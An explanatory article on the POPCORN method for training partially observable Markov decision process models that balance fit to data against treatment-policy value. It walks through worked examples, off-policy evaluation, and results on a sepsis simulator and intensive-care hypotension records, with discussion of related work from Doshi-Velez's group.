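# POPCORN and decision-focused model learning in the work of Finale Doshi-Velez

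## Why the model that fits the data best can choose badly

In decision-focused learning, researchers fit a machine learning model partly by the quality of the decisions it leads to, not only by how closely it matches recorded data. Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2020) proposed a method of this kind for medical treatment, called POPCORN (Partially Observed Prediction Constrained Reinforcement Learning), and tried it on records of low blood pressure in intensive care. Reinforcement learning uses a numerical reward to work out which actions to take.

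Finale Doshi-Velez, the senior member of that team, is a Herchel Smith Professor of computer science at Harvard and runs its Data to Actionable Knowledge lab. The questions Doshi-Velez lists for the lab include how to fit models that will be useful for later decisions and how to expose the key parts of a model so experts can inspect them. Doshi-Velez studied aerospace engineering and physics at MIT, earned a doctorate there in 2012, and joined Harvard's computer science faculty in 2014 after two years at its medical school.

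In *Towards Interpretable and Trustworthy RL for Healthcare*, Doshi-Velez points out that safety and compliance prevent a reinforcement learning program from learning by trial and error on patients, so she works from large collections of past clinical records. Nobody can then simply run a new treatment rule to see whether it is good, and a bad action may look like a good one. One safeguard is to keep the rule "compact enough to inspect by human experts". The records also have faults. Her lecture slides, *Towards Better Healthcare with AIs Made for Human Validation*, list limited fields, entry errors, patients who turn up only when they are sick, and relevant facts that nobody wrote down.

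The US National Science Foundation funded this line of work from 2018 to 2023 under award 1750358. Its aim, termed "domain-targeted interpretability" in the award's abstract (reproduced in the grant database Grantome), was to find summaries of large, many-sided data that are relevant to the decision at hand. In the abstract's example, a psychiatrist looks for patterns in the records of a group of patients. The strongest patterns may come from diabetes and heart disease, and may not help the psychiatrist choose a treatment for depression.

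Doshi-Velez was already interested in acting on partial information in her doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Nonparametric Approaches for Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Domains* (2012), which starts from the fact that doctors must often decide from a few vital signs. The models in the thesis add hidden states as the data require them, and she treats those states as "way-points" for prediction that need not correspond to anything physical. Readable structure was "a possible by-product, not a goal" in the thesis, but it is a goal in POPCORN, so the number of states has to stay small. A small model cannot describe everything in the records.

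### A patient as a hidden state

The model in POPCORN is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which actions affect a hidden state that can be observed only through noisy measurements. For an intensive care patient whose blood pressure has dropped, the hidden state is the underlying condition, which might be blood loss or a spreading infection. The measurements are monitor readings and laboratory results, such as mean arterial pressure, the average blood pressure over a heartbeat. Clinicians commonly consider a value below about 65 mmHg to be hypotension, or low blood pressure. The actions are doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Each action is followed by a reward, a score for that step, which might be high if the next pressure reading is at least 65 mmHg and lower otherwise.

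The version that Futoma and colleagues use has K possible states and consists entirely of a few tables of numbers. One table holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action. Another holds a mean and a standard deviation for every measurement in every state, since the model assumes each measurement follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The last holds the reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the patient got there.

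Since nobody sees the state, a treatment rule has to work from the belief, the probability of each hidden state given all past measurements and actions. Each new measurement updates it:

new belief in state k ∝ (probability density of the measurement in state k) × Σⱼ (old belief in state j) × (probability of moving from j to k under the action taken)

To illustrate the update with invented numbers, suppose a patient is either stable or deteriorating, and the belief that the patient is deteriorating is 31% after allowing for the past hour. Pressure readings average 75 mmHg in the stable state and 60 in the deteriorating one, with a standard deviation of 8 in both. A reading of 60 is nearly six times as probable in the deteriorating state, so the belief in that state rises to about 72%. If the reading is missing, the measurement term drops out of the formula and the belief stays at 31%, with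 no need to fill in a value.

The belief carries everything in the patient's history that the model needs for predicting what comes next. A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, given the belief. Its value is the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted:

V = Σₜ γᵗ E[rₜ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts 90% as much as an immediate one.

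### Fitting first and deciding afterwards

The standard way to get a policy from records is two-stage training. Researchers first choose the numbers in the tables to maximise the likelihood, which is how probable the model makes the recorded data. They usually do this with expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between estimating which hidden states the patients passed through and re-estimating the tables from those states. A planning algorithm then computes a policy with a high value under the finished model. Futoma and colleagues cite earlier POMDP work on heart disease, sepsis and HIV, some of it co-authored by Doshi-Velez, and all of it uses two-stage training.

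With an exact model and plenty of data, training in two stages would do no harm. But a small model of a patient is always misspecified, meaning that it is too simple or has the wrong form to match the process that produced the data. A model with five states places every patient, at every hour, in one of five conditions. It assumes that readings follow bell curves when real readings are skewed, and that the past matters only through the present state. Such a model has to leave something out, and two-stage training selects what to leave out by likelihood alone. A gain in likelihood counts the same whether it comes from a measurement that should change the treatment or from one that should not.

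### The tiger problem with a useless signal

The tiger problem, a toy problem that is a standard test for POMDP methods, shows the failure precisely. An agent faces two doors. A tiger is behind one of them, chosen at random at the start of each trial. Opening the safe door earns a reward of +1, opening the tiger's door earns −5, and either choice ends the trial. The agent can also listen for a noisy hint about where the tiger is, which earns −0.1. The discount factor is 0.9.

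In one variant, Futoma and colleagues made each listen return two numbers. The useful signal centres on 0 or 1 depending on which door is safe, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The useless signal also centres on 0 or 1, but a coin toss at the start of the trial, unrelated to the doors, decides which. Its standard deviation is only 0.1. Two doors and two results of the toss make four combinations, so four hidden states would describe both signals fully, but the model has only two.

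Consider first what the useful signal is worth. An agent that opens a door blind earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2 on average. Opening a door pays only if the probability that it is safe exceeds 5/6. A useful reading of 0.6 makes door 1 safe with a probability of about 75%, which is not enough; a reading of 0.8 raises that to about 97%. If the agent listens once and then opens whichever door looks better, it errs when the noise carries the reading past the midpoint of 0.5, which happens 4.8% of the time. The policy is worth

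−0.1 + 0.9 × (0.952 × 1 − 0.048 × 5) ≈ 0.54

and listening twice before opening raises this slightly, to about 0.58. Two states are quite enough for such a policy, provided that they stand for the two doors.

Maximum likelihood gives them another meaning. Futoma and colleagues expected this because the useless signal is the less noisy of the two, and the size of the effect takes only a line or two to work out. Let s be a signal's standard deviation. If the two states ignore the signal, one bell curve has to cover readings around both 0 and 1. Its variance is s² + 0.25, where the 0.25 comes from the centre being 0 or 1 with equal chance. If the states split by the signal, each has its own curve with variance s². The average log-density of a fitted bell curve falls by half the logarithm of its variance, so splitting the states by a signal gains

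0.5 ln((s² + 0.25) / s²)

in log-likelihood per observation. For the useful signal this is 0.5 ln(0.34/0.09) ≈ 0.66, and for the useless one 0.5 ln(0.26/0.01) ≈ 1.63. (Either split also costs about 0.69 once per trial, because the state is unknown at the start, but that cost is nearly the same for both.) The fit with the highest likelihood therefore uses its two states to track the coin toss.

Each recorded trial began with five listens, over which the difference in log-likelihood adds up to about 4.8, so the model that tracks the coin toss makes the readings of a typical trial about 120 times as probable as the model that tracks the doors does. More data would make the wrong choice more certain. Rescaling the measurements before fitting, as analysts often do, would not help either, because the gain depends only on how far apart the two centres are relative to the noise.

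Planning cannot fix this problem. In a model whose states contain no information about the doors, opening either door has an expected reward of −2 in both states, however long the agent has listened. The best policy under that model is to keep listening and never open a door. Listening has a reward of −0.1 per step, so doing it forever gives a discounted total of −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1, while a policy based on a two-state model of the doors could have earned 0.58.

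Adding states would solve this case, but the approach does not scale. Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez considered a version with K doors and D signals, only one of which is useful, in an earlier workshop paper, *Prediction-Constrained POMDPs*. A perfect description of the data needs K to the power D states, while K states are enough for an optimal policy. With two doors and sixteen signals, that is 65,536 states compared with two. No clinician could read through the larger model, and few hospitals have enough records to fit it.

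### Training for value alone

Value-only training instead ignores the likelihood and chooses the model's parameters only for the value of the resulting policy. In the tiger problem, this favors using the two states for the doors. But the value depends on the model only through the actions it leads to, so very different models can score almost equally well.

The tiger problem shows how far such a model can drift from the data. An accurate two-state model has the useful signal centred on 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Moving the centres to −9 and 10 and widening the standard deviation to about 1.31 leaves the ratio of the two densities unchanged, so every possible reading produces exactly the same belief about the doors as before. A planner using the altered model would overestimate the benefit of listening again and wait for a little more certainty, but when it did open a door it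 would still be right at least 96% of the time. Yet the model describes the signal very badly, predicting readings near −9 and 10 when the real ones lie around 0 and 1. Optimising for value alone would do little to correct these parameters.

This hardly matters in a toy problem, but it matters when treating patients, because Futoma and colleagues' reasons for learning a model, and not just a policy, depend on the model describing the patient well. Clinicians can compare its forecasts with what happened next, which is one of the few checks available to people who cannot experiment. They can also check whether its states make clinical sense, and the states may suggest hypotheses. Models of this kind tend to need fewer records than methods that learn a policy directly.

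Futoma and colleagues also object that methods trained only for policy quality typically cannot handle missing data, which are common in clinical records because nobody orders every laboratory test every hour. Many such methods use neural networks that expect complete inputs. A POMDP trained only for value can still leave missing measurements out when it calculates its belief, but the belief then depends on how the model represents the remaining measurements and the transitions between states. Value-only training gives little assurance that either is realistic, so POPCORN includes both the likelihood and the value in its training objective.

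## How POPCORN trains a model for both prediction and treatment choice

The idea of combining both goals in one objective came from work on topic models. A topic model summarises each document as a blend of a few topics, which are sets of words that tend to occur together. In medical records, the "words" are codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs. In *Prediction-Constrained Training for Semi-Supervised Mixture and Topic Models*, Hughes, Weiner and colleagues (2017) wanted topics that describe the records well and also predict a label, such as whether a treatment will work.

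Maximising the joint likelihood of the data and the label barely changes the topics, because one label has almost no weight against thousands of codes. Counting the label many times gives it more weight but creates a mismatch between training and use, because the label helps determine a patient's topics during training, while a doctor using the model has only the record and does not know the label yet.

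Hughes and colleagues instead maximised the likelihood of the records while requiring predictions of the label from the record alone to reach a set accuracy. They called this prediction-constrained training, which gives POPCORN the middle of its name. *Semi-Supervised Prediction-Constrained Topic Models* (Hughes, Hope and colleagues, 2018) applied it to the records of about 37,000 patients with depression, which contained 5,126 different codes, to predict which of 11 antidepressants would work for each patient.

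In their 2018 workshop paper, Futoma and colleagues applied the idea to POMDPs, replacing label accuracy with policy value. They used two sets of simulated records, one to compute the likelihood and one to estimate the value. POPCORN uses a single set for both, because a hospital cannot collect a second set under a more convenient policy.

### A minimum value for the policy

Let θ stand for all the numbers in the model's tables, and π_θ for the policy that a planning algorithm computes from them. POPCORN's objective is to

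maximise log-likelihood(θ), subject to V(π_θ) ≥ ε

where ε is the lowest policy value that a domain expert would accept. Futoma and colleagues prefer this form because it expresses what they want, which is the best description of the data that does not lead to poor decisions. But constrained problems are hard to solve, so in practice they maximise a weighted sum:

log-likelihood(θ) + λ V(π_θ)

Setting λ to 0 gives two-stage training, and a very large λ approaches value-only training. POPCORN divides the log-likelihood by the number of recorded measurements so that a given λ has a similar effect on large and small datasets. The largest λ reported for the intensive care records is about 0.316. At that setting, one extra unit of policy value offsets an average drop of 27% in the probability the model assigns to each measurement.

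The paper calls the two forms equivalent, as Hughes and colleagues had done for topic models. One direction of this holds. A model that maximises the weighted sum is also the best-fitting model among all those with at least its own policy value, since any better one would have a larger sum. But the reverse can fail when the problem is non-convex, and both groups acknowledge that theirs is. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that only three models are possible:

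| Model | Log-likelihood | Policy value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | −1 | 1 |

If ε is 0.4, the constrained problem selects B, which fits better than C and has enough value. In the weighted sum, B beats A only if λ is above 1.2 and beats C only if λ is below 0.8, so no λ selects B.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same point for a smooth function of one variable, where every penalty weight pushes the solution to one end of the interval and the constrained answer lies in between. They also point out that because a weight sets only the rate of exchange between objectives, someone who needs a particular level of one has to guess a weight, train the model, check the result and try again. In their example, it took seven training runs to get a neural network with half its parameters set to zero. They recommend adjusting the weight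 during training, raising it while the requirement is unmet and lowering it once the requirement is more than met.

Futoma and colleagues keep λ fixed in each run and try five values per problem, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. They never set ε in their experiments, so the policy values they report are the ones training reached with each λ, and no clinician specified them in advance.

### Computing the likelihood

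Training starts from random tables and improves them by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts every number slightly in the direction that raises the objective. The intensive care application has five states, 20 actions and nine measurements. This gives roughly 2,300 numbers to adjust, because each measurement has its own mean and standard deviation for every combination of state and preceding action.

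Each step begins with a pass through every patient's record. For this purpose the POMDP is an input-output hidden Markov model, in which the actions are inputs and the measurements are outputs. The belief update supplies the likelihood almost for free. In the earlier example, a patient had a 31% chance of deteriorating before a pressure reading of 60 mmHg arrived. The model's probability density for that reading was

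0.69 × 0.0086 + 0.31 × 0.0499 ≈ 0.021

where the two densities are those of the stable and the deteriorating state. Dividing by this number is what makes the new beliefs add up to 1. Its logarithm, about −3.8, is the reading's contribution to the log-likelihood, and the total adds up such terms over all readings and patients. A missing reading contributes nothing. The calculation takes the clinicians' actions as given, so the model does not have to predict them.

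### Solving for a policy

The planner has to find a good action for each of infinitely many possible beliefs. It uses the fact that a fixed plan's value at any belief is a weighted average of its values in the hidden states. In the tiger problem, the plan "open door 1" is worth 1 if door 1 is safe and −5 if it is not. If the agent believes with probability b that door 1 is safe, the plan is worth b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−5). The pair (1, −5) is the plan's alpha-vector, which lists what the plan is worth in each hidden state. The plan "listen once, then open the door more likely to be safe" is worth about 0.54 in either state when the agent starts out undecided, so its alpha-vector is (0.54, 0.54). The planner keeps a set of alpha-vectors and, at any belief, follows the plan with the highest value. If the only plans were these two and "open door 2", the agent would open door 1 once b exceeded about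 92%.

The number of alpha-vectors in an exact solution grows exponentially, even for small problems. Point-based value iteration, the approximate method that POPCORN uses, improves the plans only at a limited set of beliefs. The set starts with one belief that is spread evenly over the states and one for each state that is nearly certain of it. The algorithm then adds beliefs that a patient could actually reach and that lie far from those already in the set. At each belief it performs a backup, which looks one step ahead:

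V(b) = maxₐ [ r(b, a) + γ Σ_g P(g | b, a) V(b′) ]

Here r(b, a) is the expected immediate reward of action a, g is what the next measurements show, and b′ is the belief after seeing them.

This sum would be impossible to compute if g ranged over every possible combination of blood pressure, heart rate and the rest. Hoey and Poupart, in *Solving POMDPs with Continuous or Large Discrete Observation Spaces*, noticed that the planner can treat two readings as one if they lead to the same plan. In their version of the tiger problem, the agent hears the tiger somewhere along a line from left to right. An agent that is 85% sure the tiger is on the left should open the right door after a sound at any position below 0.28, listen again between 0.28 and 1.33, and open the left door above that. The planner can therefore replace the continuous range of sounds with three groups, with no loss of information.

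The boundaries between groups are hard to calculate when there are many measurements at once. POPCORN follows Hoey and Poupart in drawing random measurements from the model for each state and action and counting how many fall into each group. The number of draws needed for a given accuracy depends on the number of plans, not the number of measurements taken at once, which is convenient for clinical data.

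### Making the planner differentiable

Gradient ascent uses the slope of the policy's value, which is how much the value changes when the tables change slightly. This slope isn't useful if the planner always picks the best option. A small change to the tables usually leaves the best option the same, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Where a small change does switch the best option, the policy changes abruptly and the slope is undefined.

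The algorithm makes four such choices: the best plan after each group of measurements, the best action at each belief, the group to which each random draw belongs, and the plan to follow when treating a patient. Futoma and colleagues replace all four with a softmax, which takes a weighted mixture of the options. An option with value x has a weight proportional to exp(x/0.01), where 0.01 is the temperature. A low temperature keeps the mixture close to a strict choice. If two plans have values of 0.54 and 0.52, their weights are 88% and 12%. If the values are 0.54 and 0.44, the second plan has a weight of less than 0.01%, and the gradient through that choice nearly vanishes again.

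In the workshop paper, the temperature started at 1 and fell to 0.1. Futoma and colleagues tried a gradual reduction for POPCORN, but it added noise and slowed training, so they fixed the temperature at 0.01 from the start. The softmax policy also gives several actions some probability, which makes its value easier to estimate from records.

Running the planner to completion after every small change to the tables would take too long, so POPCORN keeps the alpha-vectors and beliefs from the previous step and runs one to five rounds of backups on them. As a result, the policy always lags slightly behind the model. Over hundreds of steps, the stored plans can end up based on outdated tables, so the program discards them every 250 or 500 steps and restarts the planner from scratch.

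After estimating the policy's value, the program computes the gradient by working backwards through the calculation. A change in the tables affects the estimate by altering both the model's beliefs about each patient and the alpha-vectors that turn those beliefs into actions. Every step uses the full dataset because random subsets would add more noise to an already noisy calculation.

The result still depends on the starting point. The likelihood alone has many local peaks, where any small change lowers it although a better solution exists elsewhere. Futoma and colleagues therefore train each model from 25 random starts and keep the result with the highest objective on the training data. The workshop version needed more help, so at the start of training the program narrowed the standard deviations of measurements correlated with reward and widened the others to guide the search towards the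 right answer.

### Estimating the value of a policy nobody has tried

The records show what happened under the clinicians' own policy, so POPCORN needs off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's value from data collected under the behavior policy. It gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. The weight of patient n at time t is a product over all the steps so far:

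ρₙₜ = ∏ₛ (probability of the recorded action at step s under the new policy) / (its probability under the behavior policy)

The estimator, consistent weighted per-decision importance sampling (CWPDIS), takes a weighted average of the recorded rewards at each time and adds the averages up with the usual discount:

V̂ = Σₜ γᵗ (Σₙ ρₙₜ rₙₜ) / (Σₙ ρₙₜ)

Suppose two patients have rewards of 1 and 0.4 at some hour. The plain average is 0.7. If the new policy matches the first patient's treatment more closely than the second's, giving weights of 2 and 0.5, the estimate for that hour is (2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) / 2.5 = 0.88.

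Because the weights multiply, modest hourly differences between the new policy and the clinicians' habits can make some patients count far more than others. An intensive care record in this work has up to 71 actions. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the clinicians to take each action in one patient's record, that patient's final weight is 1.1 to the power 71, or nearly 870. Another patient's weight is about 0.0006 if the policy is 0.9 times as likely to take each action. The first patient then counts about 1.5 million times as much as the second.

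Because CWPDIS divides by the sum of the weights, its estimate for each hour always lies between the lowest and highest recorded rewards. The estimate can therefore look plausible even when one weight is much larger than the rest and the result depends almost entirely on one patient.

Gottesman, Johansson, Doshi-Velez (the senior author) and colleagues measured how severe this problem can be in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). They evaluated a learned policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 3,855 patients. The policy always chose a single action, so any disagreement with the clinicians reduced a patient's weight to zero. On average, only 25 patients kept a weight above zero, and these had unusually short stays. Even a policy that always copied the clinicians' most common action left only 167 with a weight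 above zero. One estimator ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others, because the only patients who matched it had not been ill enough to need treatment.

### Keeping the estimate usable

In POPCORN's simulated tests CWPDIS was reliable, but on the hospital records its variance was too high to use. Futoma and colleagues made two changes. One adds a penalty based on the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of patients on whom the estimate really rests:

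ESSₜ = (Σₙ ρₙₜ)² / Σₙ ρₙₜ²

Four patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If the weights are 10, 1, 1 and 1, it is 13² / 103, or about 1.6. The full objective is

log-likelihood(θ) + λ [ V̂(π_θ) − λ_ESS / √ESS ]

where ESS is the sum of the ESSₜ over all time steps, and λ_ESS is 4 for the hospital data. The penalty is 0.4 when the total is 100 and 0.04 when it is 10,000. Since the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the term in brackets works much like a cautious lower estimate of the value.

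However, summing over time can leave a policy with only a small penalty even when its estimate for the third day depends on very few patients. The weights are nearly equal in the first hours and become more uneven later, so the early hours contribute most of the total.

The other change prohibits any action to which the behavior policy gives a probability below 3%, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. A patient's weight can then grow by a factor of at most about 33 in one step. The restriction also keeps the policy away from treatments about which the records contain little evidence, and Futoma and colleagues describe it as a soft form of safety. Gottesman and colleagues had recommended such restrictions. In their sepsis data, a learning algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, because the data included many deaths after aggressive treatment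 and almost no examples of the alternative. The restriction does mean that POPCORN can only choose among actions that clinicians already take fairly often.

All of this depends on knowing the behavior policy, which was not recorded and has to be estimated. For each patient and hour, Futoma and colleagues find the 100 most similar situations in the data and count how often clinicians took each action. A critical care physician helped them define similarity, using the nine measurements and the treatments already given. If the recorded action appears in none of the 100 situations, they set its probability to 3% to avoid dividing by zero. The reweighting cannot correct for anything that influenced the clinicians but is missing from the record, such as how ill a patient looked. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test on the data can show that such factors are absent.

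### Why the rewards have their own fitting step

The gradient changes the transitions, means and standard deviations, but not the table of rewards. After each step, a separate least-squares calculation fits that table to the recorded rewards. Futoma and colleagues explain that if the gradient also changed the rewards, the program could "hallucinate" a good policy by raising all the rewards in the model.

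This explanation does not quite fit the method, because CWPDIS uses the rewards in the records, not those in the table. Doubling every entry in the table would double the planner's forecast of how well patients will do, but the ranking of the plans would stay the same. The CWPDIS estimate would change only slightly, because the softmax becomes sharper when the differences between plans grow.

In their 2018 workshop paper, Futoma and colleagues write that they cannot rely on the planner's forecast to measure a policy's value, because a misspecified model could predict an arbitrarily high reward. Holding the reward table fixed would not prevent this, since a model could also predict that every treatment leads to the healthiest state. The error can be large even when the model is not trained to maximise the forecast. In the sepsis study, the fitted model forecast a value of 70, on a scale where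 the clinicians' policy was worth about 30 and a policy under which every patient survived would be worth about 50.

A better reason to fit the rewards separately in POPCORN is that the reward table keeps describing the rewards that followed each action. If gradient updates could change the table, they would move its entries to whatever values led to a policy with a higher estimated value, and a clinician could no longer read from it how well patients in a given state tend to do. The likelihood also excludes the rewards, so the treatment goal can influence what the hidden states mean only through the value term.

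## What POPCORN did in simulations and on intensive-care records

Futoma and colleagues compared POPCORN with two-stage training and value-only training on the tiger problem, a sepsis simulator and hospital records. In the simulations they could measure each finished policy's value by running it, but on the hospital records they could only estimate it.

### Three versions of the tiger problem

For each version of the tiger problem, the models learned only from 1,000 recorded trials of 5 to 15 steps, in which the agent listened five times and then acted at random. All the models had two hidden states. Futoma and colleagues then ran each policy for another 1,000 trials.

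The first version includes the useless signal that the likelihood favors. As expected from the arithmetic, two-stage training produced the best-fitting model but a poor policy. POPCORN produced a better policy, and its model fitted the data noticeably better than the one from value-only training. Two-stage training also failed when Futoma and colleagues used up to 16 signals, only one of them useful. As they added signals, the difference in fit between POPCORN and value-only training shrank, because the likelihood covers all the signals together and a two-state model can describe only a few of them.

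In the second version both signals are equally noisy, but 80% of the useful readings are missing. This roughly imitates an important laboratory test that clinicians seldom order, alongside vital signs that they always record. A model gains about 0.66 in log-likelihood per reading by tracking either signal, but because most of the useful readings are missing, tracking the useful signal gains only about 0.13 each time the agent listens. Futoma and colleagues varied the missing share from 10% to 95%, and two-stage training always produced a model that fit well but had a very poor policy. Fit and policy value generally fell as more readings went missing.

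The third version has a single signal, but its noise does not follow a bell curve. Overall, the readings come from an equal mixture of two bell curves, a narrow one centred on 0 and a wide one centred on 1. The agent hears only negative readings if the first door is safe and only positive ones if the second is. One reading's sign therefore shows which door is safe, and an agent that knew this could earn −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8.

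| Method | Log-likelihood per reading | Policy value |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage training | −0.76 | −0.57 |
| POPCORN | −0.92 | 0.50 |
| Hand-made solution | −0.95 | 0.20 |

Two-stage training recovered the two bell curves of the mixture, which describe the readings very well. But the narrow curve covers positive and negative values equally, so it cannot be used to tell the doors apart. POPCORN shifted its two states to match the doors more closely, which made each reading about 15% less probable on average.

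POPCORN also beat the hand-made solution, in which Futoma and colleagues used their knowledge of which door was safe to fit one bell curve to the negative readings and another to the positive ones. Given the distributions they chose, the curves centre on about −0.19 and 0.84, and the second is nearly three times as wide. A reading of 0.05 means that the second door is safe, but it is about three times as probable under the first door's curve as under the second's. When bell curves cannot match the data, giving each state the right meaning does not guarantee the best policy.

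Value-only training performed almost identically to POPCORN on both measures in this version, so the case for keeping the likelihood depends on the other two versions. Futoma and colleagues also found value-only training less stable. They designed each version so that the likelihood would mislead two-stage training, which proves that this failure can happen but not how often it happens in medicine.

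### The sepsis simulator

The next test used Oberst and Sontag's coarse sepsis simulator, in which a patient can be in any of 1,440 states. The model receives four vital signs, recorded in levels such as low, normal and high, and whether the patient has diabetes. Futoma and colleagues added noise to all five observations. Three treatments, each on or off, give eight possible actions. The reward is 0 until the episode ends, after at most 20 steps, and then +1 or −1.

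The training data were 2,500 simulated patients whose treatment was optimal 86% of the time and otherwise random. Futoma and colleagues chose five hidden states for the models "somewhat arbitrarily", but other numbers gave similar results. Choosing treatments at random has a value of −0.72, and the policy from two-stage training was barely better. The policies from POPCORN and value-only training were well above that and about equal in value, but POPCORN's model fitted the data much better.

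No method came near the optimum. Part of the shortfall was unavoidable, because the optimum is calculated for someone who sees the patient's true state without noise. Futoma and colleagues also blame the small number of states and the random treatments in the data. They say they wanted to show the trade-off between fit and value, not to solve the simulator.

### Low blood pressure in intensive care

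The hospital records came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Futoma and colleagues selected 10,142 stays of adults who had at least three low readings of mean arterial pressure in their first 72 hours. They divided each stay into hours and used nine measurements:

- mean arterial pressure, heart rate and urine output
- lactate, which rises when organs may be suffering damage
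- the Glasgow coma score, a measure of consciousness
- creatinine, bilirubin and platelets, from blood tests
- the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes

Four levels of fluids and five of vasopressors make 20 possible actions. In about 85% of the hours, the patient received neither.

A critical care physician helped design the reward. It is 1 if the next pressure reading is at least 65 mmHg, and it falls in stages to 0 for readings below 30. Patients producing enough urine can have a somewhat lower pressure before the reward drops, since clinicians worry less about them. Futoma and colleagues split the stays into five parts and tested on each in turn after training on the other four. They set λ, the weight on policy value, to about 0.003, 0.03 and 0.3 in separate runs.

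On the intensive-care records, as in the simulations, two-stage training had a substantially lower estimated policy value than POPCORN, and value-only training had a substantially lower likelihood. Raising λ improved POPCORN's policies.

Futoma and colleagues tested forecasts by giving each model the first 12 hours of a stay and predicting up to 12 hours ahead. Two-stage training was generally the most accurate, and POPCORN was often close to it when λ was small. Value-only training did far worse, with errors for blood pressure and urine output several orders of magnitude larger and predictions far outside the range of the data. The models use the logarithms of the measurements, so a moderate error in a state's average on that scale can make a forecast wrong by a large factor.

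Two-stage training produced states with nearly the same distribution of blood pressure, so its policy would recommend similar treatment for most patients. Value-only training produced states that were far apart, and some of their distributions for other measurements were almost a single point. POPCORN's states were distinct but less extreme.

Even with only five states, such a model takes work to read, because each pairing of a state with one of the 20 preceding actions has its own curve for each measurement. That makes 100 curves for blood pressure alone and 900 for all nine measurements. The published curves also come from the model with λ at about 0.03, while the published treatment probabilities come from the one at about 0.3. The forecasts were best at small λ and the policies at large λ, so a hospital would have to choose one model and accept somewhat worse forecasts or treatment.

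In a last experiment, Futoma and colleagues changed the goal. They kept each model's states and transitions, fitted a new reward table that penalised high lactate, and computed a new policy. The models from POPCORN and two-stage training transferred reasonably well, but the value-only model did much worse, despite its high estimated value on the original goal. This supports keeping the likelihood in the objective, since including it trained the models to fit lactate before lactate was part of the reward. However, the experiment tested only one change of goal, and lactate was already among the nine measurements.

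### What the hospital results can support

Futoma and colleagues claim only that their results suggest POPCORN might produce a policy about as good as the clinicians' own, or slightly better. Even that depends on the off-policy estimate. Unlike two-stage training, POPCORN trains its policies to score well on the same kind of estimate later used to evaluate them. Testing on held-out patients guards against a policy that merely fits the quirks of its training set, but not against an estimate that is wrong in the same direction for all patients, as it would be if the behavior policy were badly estimated.

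Hidden confounding, the influence of factors missing from the records, could cause that kind of error. If doctors gave vasopressors to patients who looked sicker than their records showed, the drugs would appear less useful than they are. Futoma and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes no hidden confounding. Their sepsis simulations could not test this assumption because all five variables were visible. Oberst and Sontag had hidden two variables in the same simulator to demonstrate how off-policy evaluation fails.

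The ban on actions with a probability below 3% also limited how far the policies could differ from practice. The 19 actions other than "no treatment" account for about 15% of the hours, or less than 1% each on average, so a policy could choose an active treatment only where clinicians used it unusually often for similar patients. Futoma and colleagues found that POPCORN's treatment probabilities were the closest to the clinicians', while two-stage training produced a policy less likely to treat aggressively.

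Blood pressure is a convenient reward because it responds within the hour, but it is a poor substitute for health. Vasopressors are given to raise it, and the reward does not penalize their side effects or include survival. A physician advised on the design, but no clinician tested whether the states in the finished model made sense. Futoma and colleagues call their inspection of the curves exploratory and leave working with clinicians to study individual patients for future work.

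### Recommending treatment only where clinicians disagree

Doshi-Velez's group worked on several of these problems in its next work on hypotension. In a 2021 workshop paper, *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment*, the group argued that fixed time steps lose detail and force a policy to decide at every step. It proposed compressing each patient's stay into a few "decision points", where the records support more than one treatment.

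In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to 15,653 stays in MIMIC-III. They first learned a measure of similarity between patients, giving more weight to whatever best predicted the clinicians' choices. A moment counted as a decision point if clinicians had chosen each of at least two treatments for 20 or more very similar patients. Grouping these moments reduced 102,844 time points with low blood pressure to 19 "decision regions". The policy makes a choice only when a patient enters one of these regions, and its options are no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or both fluids and vasopressors.

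Fewer decisions make the policy easier to evaluate because the weights are multiplied over fewer steps. In the earlier example, the weight was nearly 870 after 71 hourly decisions, but it would be only 1.6 after five. The learned policies of Zhang and colleagues had effective sample sizes between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. Earlier attempts on the same data had relied on a few hundred patients or fewer. The learned policies had higher estimated values than current practice, but Zhang and colleagues treat this only as a reason to inspect the recommendations closely.

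The inspection shows how much the choice of reward matters. Zhang and colleagues computed one policy for blood pressure and two for survival, each with a different reward. In one region the patients had borderline low blood pressure but otherwise unremarkable measurements. The blood pressure policy matched the clinicians, who tended to give vasopressors, while both survival policies recommended no treatment. POPCORN's reward is also based on blood pressure, so it could favor the same unnecessary treatment.

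In the two regions with the most severe hypotension, two of the three policies recommended doing nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients were likely to die regardless of treatment, so the algorithm estimated little benefit from treating them. The method's main advantage is that a clinician can spot such a recommendation in a list of 19 and question it.

Clinicians on the project questioned the results, and the team responded by adding measurements and narrowing the patient group. Zhang and colleagues read the progress notes of 50 patients whose doctors had departed from the policy. They found general plans, such as weaning a patient off vasopressors, but no reasons for particular choices. They accept that some regions may still have hidden confounders.

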